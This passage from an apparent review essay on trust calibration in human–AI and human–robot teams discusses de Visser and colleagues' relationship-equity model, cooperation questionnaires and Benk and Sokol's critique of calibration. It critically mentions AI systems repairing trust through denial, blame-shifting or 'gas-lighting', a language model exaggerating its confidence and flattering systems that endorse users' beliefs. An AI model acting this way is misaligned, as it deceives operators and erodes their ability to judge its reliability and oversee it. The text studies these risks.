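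They plan to turn these criteria into a scoring rubric and test it with people. For now, the criteria do not settle the hard cases. To anticipate a person's needs, a machine must adapt to that person, which is what threatens calibration. The prioritisation criterion could even favour the search robot that gave distrustful operators bad advice, because the bad advice improved the team's score. The ability criterion requires a machine to report when it lacks resources, but none of the five criteria requires its confidence reports to mean the same thing to every operator.

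*Towards a Theory of Longitudinal Trust Calibration in Human–Robot Teams* (de Visser, Peeters and colleagues, 2020) proposes a measure of how trust builds up over time, inspired by research on couples. It keeps calibration as the standard but adds "relationship equity", the goodwill that accumulates between a person and a robot. To calculate this, a researcher plots the running total of positive acts minus negative ones and takes the area under the curve. If a robot does three helpful things and then makes a mistake, the running totals are 1, 2, 3 and 2, which add up to 8. If the mistake comes first, they are −1, 0, 1 and 2, which add up to 2. The same four acts therefore produce more goodwill when the mistake comes last.

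Goodwill may soften the effect of later mistakes. This may keep a team together, but it may also prevent an operator from noticing that a robot has become less reliable.

In the theory, the robot also actively calibrates trust. It predicts when it will do better or worse than the person expects, and it lowers expectations before a likely failure or repairs trust afterwards. The listed repair methods include apologies and explanations, but also denial, blaming others and "gas-lighting", defined as stating that no error occurred. De Visser and colleagues describe repair as a remedy for trust that is too low, but a false denial raises trust whether or not it was too low. A system that chose whichever method worked best would be a clear case of responsive presentation.

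Formal work agreements, another part of the theory, are more useful for calibration. They specify what one party owes the other and when. For example, an agreement might require a car to show its driver an amber light whenever the camera loses both lane edges for half a second. This reporting rule is fixed in advance, and anyone can check whether the car follows it. De Visser and colleagues predict that teams with more goodwill will make fewer formal agreements. If so, operators would give up this protection when they trust a system most. That is also when the language model in the Confidence Game exaggerated most.

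Neither approach yet provides a measurable standard for when trust is deserved. De Visser and colleagues deliberately left the measurement of trust open and said their model was not ready for computational use. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) offers two tested questionnaires, one on how cooperative a partner seems and the other on the feeling of being a team. Across three studies, 409 participants rated human partners highest, a rule-based agent second, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning lowest. But the questionnaires measure perceptions, and a flattering system could earn high ratings without deserving them. Researchers would still have to measure how well the person and system perform together on tasks with known outcomes to find out whether the system's responses help.

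### Trust as one strategy among many

Benk and Sokol question whether trust should be the aim at all. They begin with the difference between making a choice and deciding how to make it. Their hiker at the fork has to choose a path, but also decide whether to choose now, wait for the fog to clear, turn back or ask somebody. They draw on Sunstein and Ullmann-Margalit's (1999) list of strategies for reducing the burden of decisions, which includes following rules or routines, taking small steps and delegating. Relying on an AI's recommendation is a form of delegating. Calibration helps people judge whether the AI should be trusted with the task, but not whether delegating was the right strategy.

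They distinguish small-world problems, whose options and outcomes are known, from large-world problems, where some of these are unknown or unknowable. Calibration suits small-world problems because it compares trust with a known standard of correctness. They argue that researchers studying large-world problems often create such a standard by simplifying the problem, which leaves out the hardest part, working out what the options and goals are. They want AI to help people structure decisions and choose strategies, and would judge a decision partly by how well it represented the person's goals.

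Benk and Sokol admit that this is hard to accept when things go wrong, since few people would call the injured hiker's decision a success. They also consider the reply that calibration only needs a better formal definition. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) take a similar view in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*. They want experimenters to tell participants the available actions, the scoring rule and the prior information, so that there is a best response to compare with the participants' own. Benk and Sokol answer that this works only once the problem is settled. They accept the value of calibration for well-defined problems but criticize it as a general-purpose method.

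Their alternative still requires trust. Someone who asks an AI which goals to consider relies on it for something more important, and harder to check, than a choice between two paths. If the AI tends to endorse whatever the person already believes, it could endorse their goals as easily as their factual beliefs, and no outcome would reveal the mistake.

Some of the other strategies on the list protect operators from responsive reports because they don't use the reports. An operator can make it a rule to do any task by hand if a failure could injure someone, or to hand over only work that is easy to undo. A change in what "sure" means can't mislead this operator about the tasks they keep, but they go without the automation's help on those tasks.
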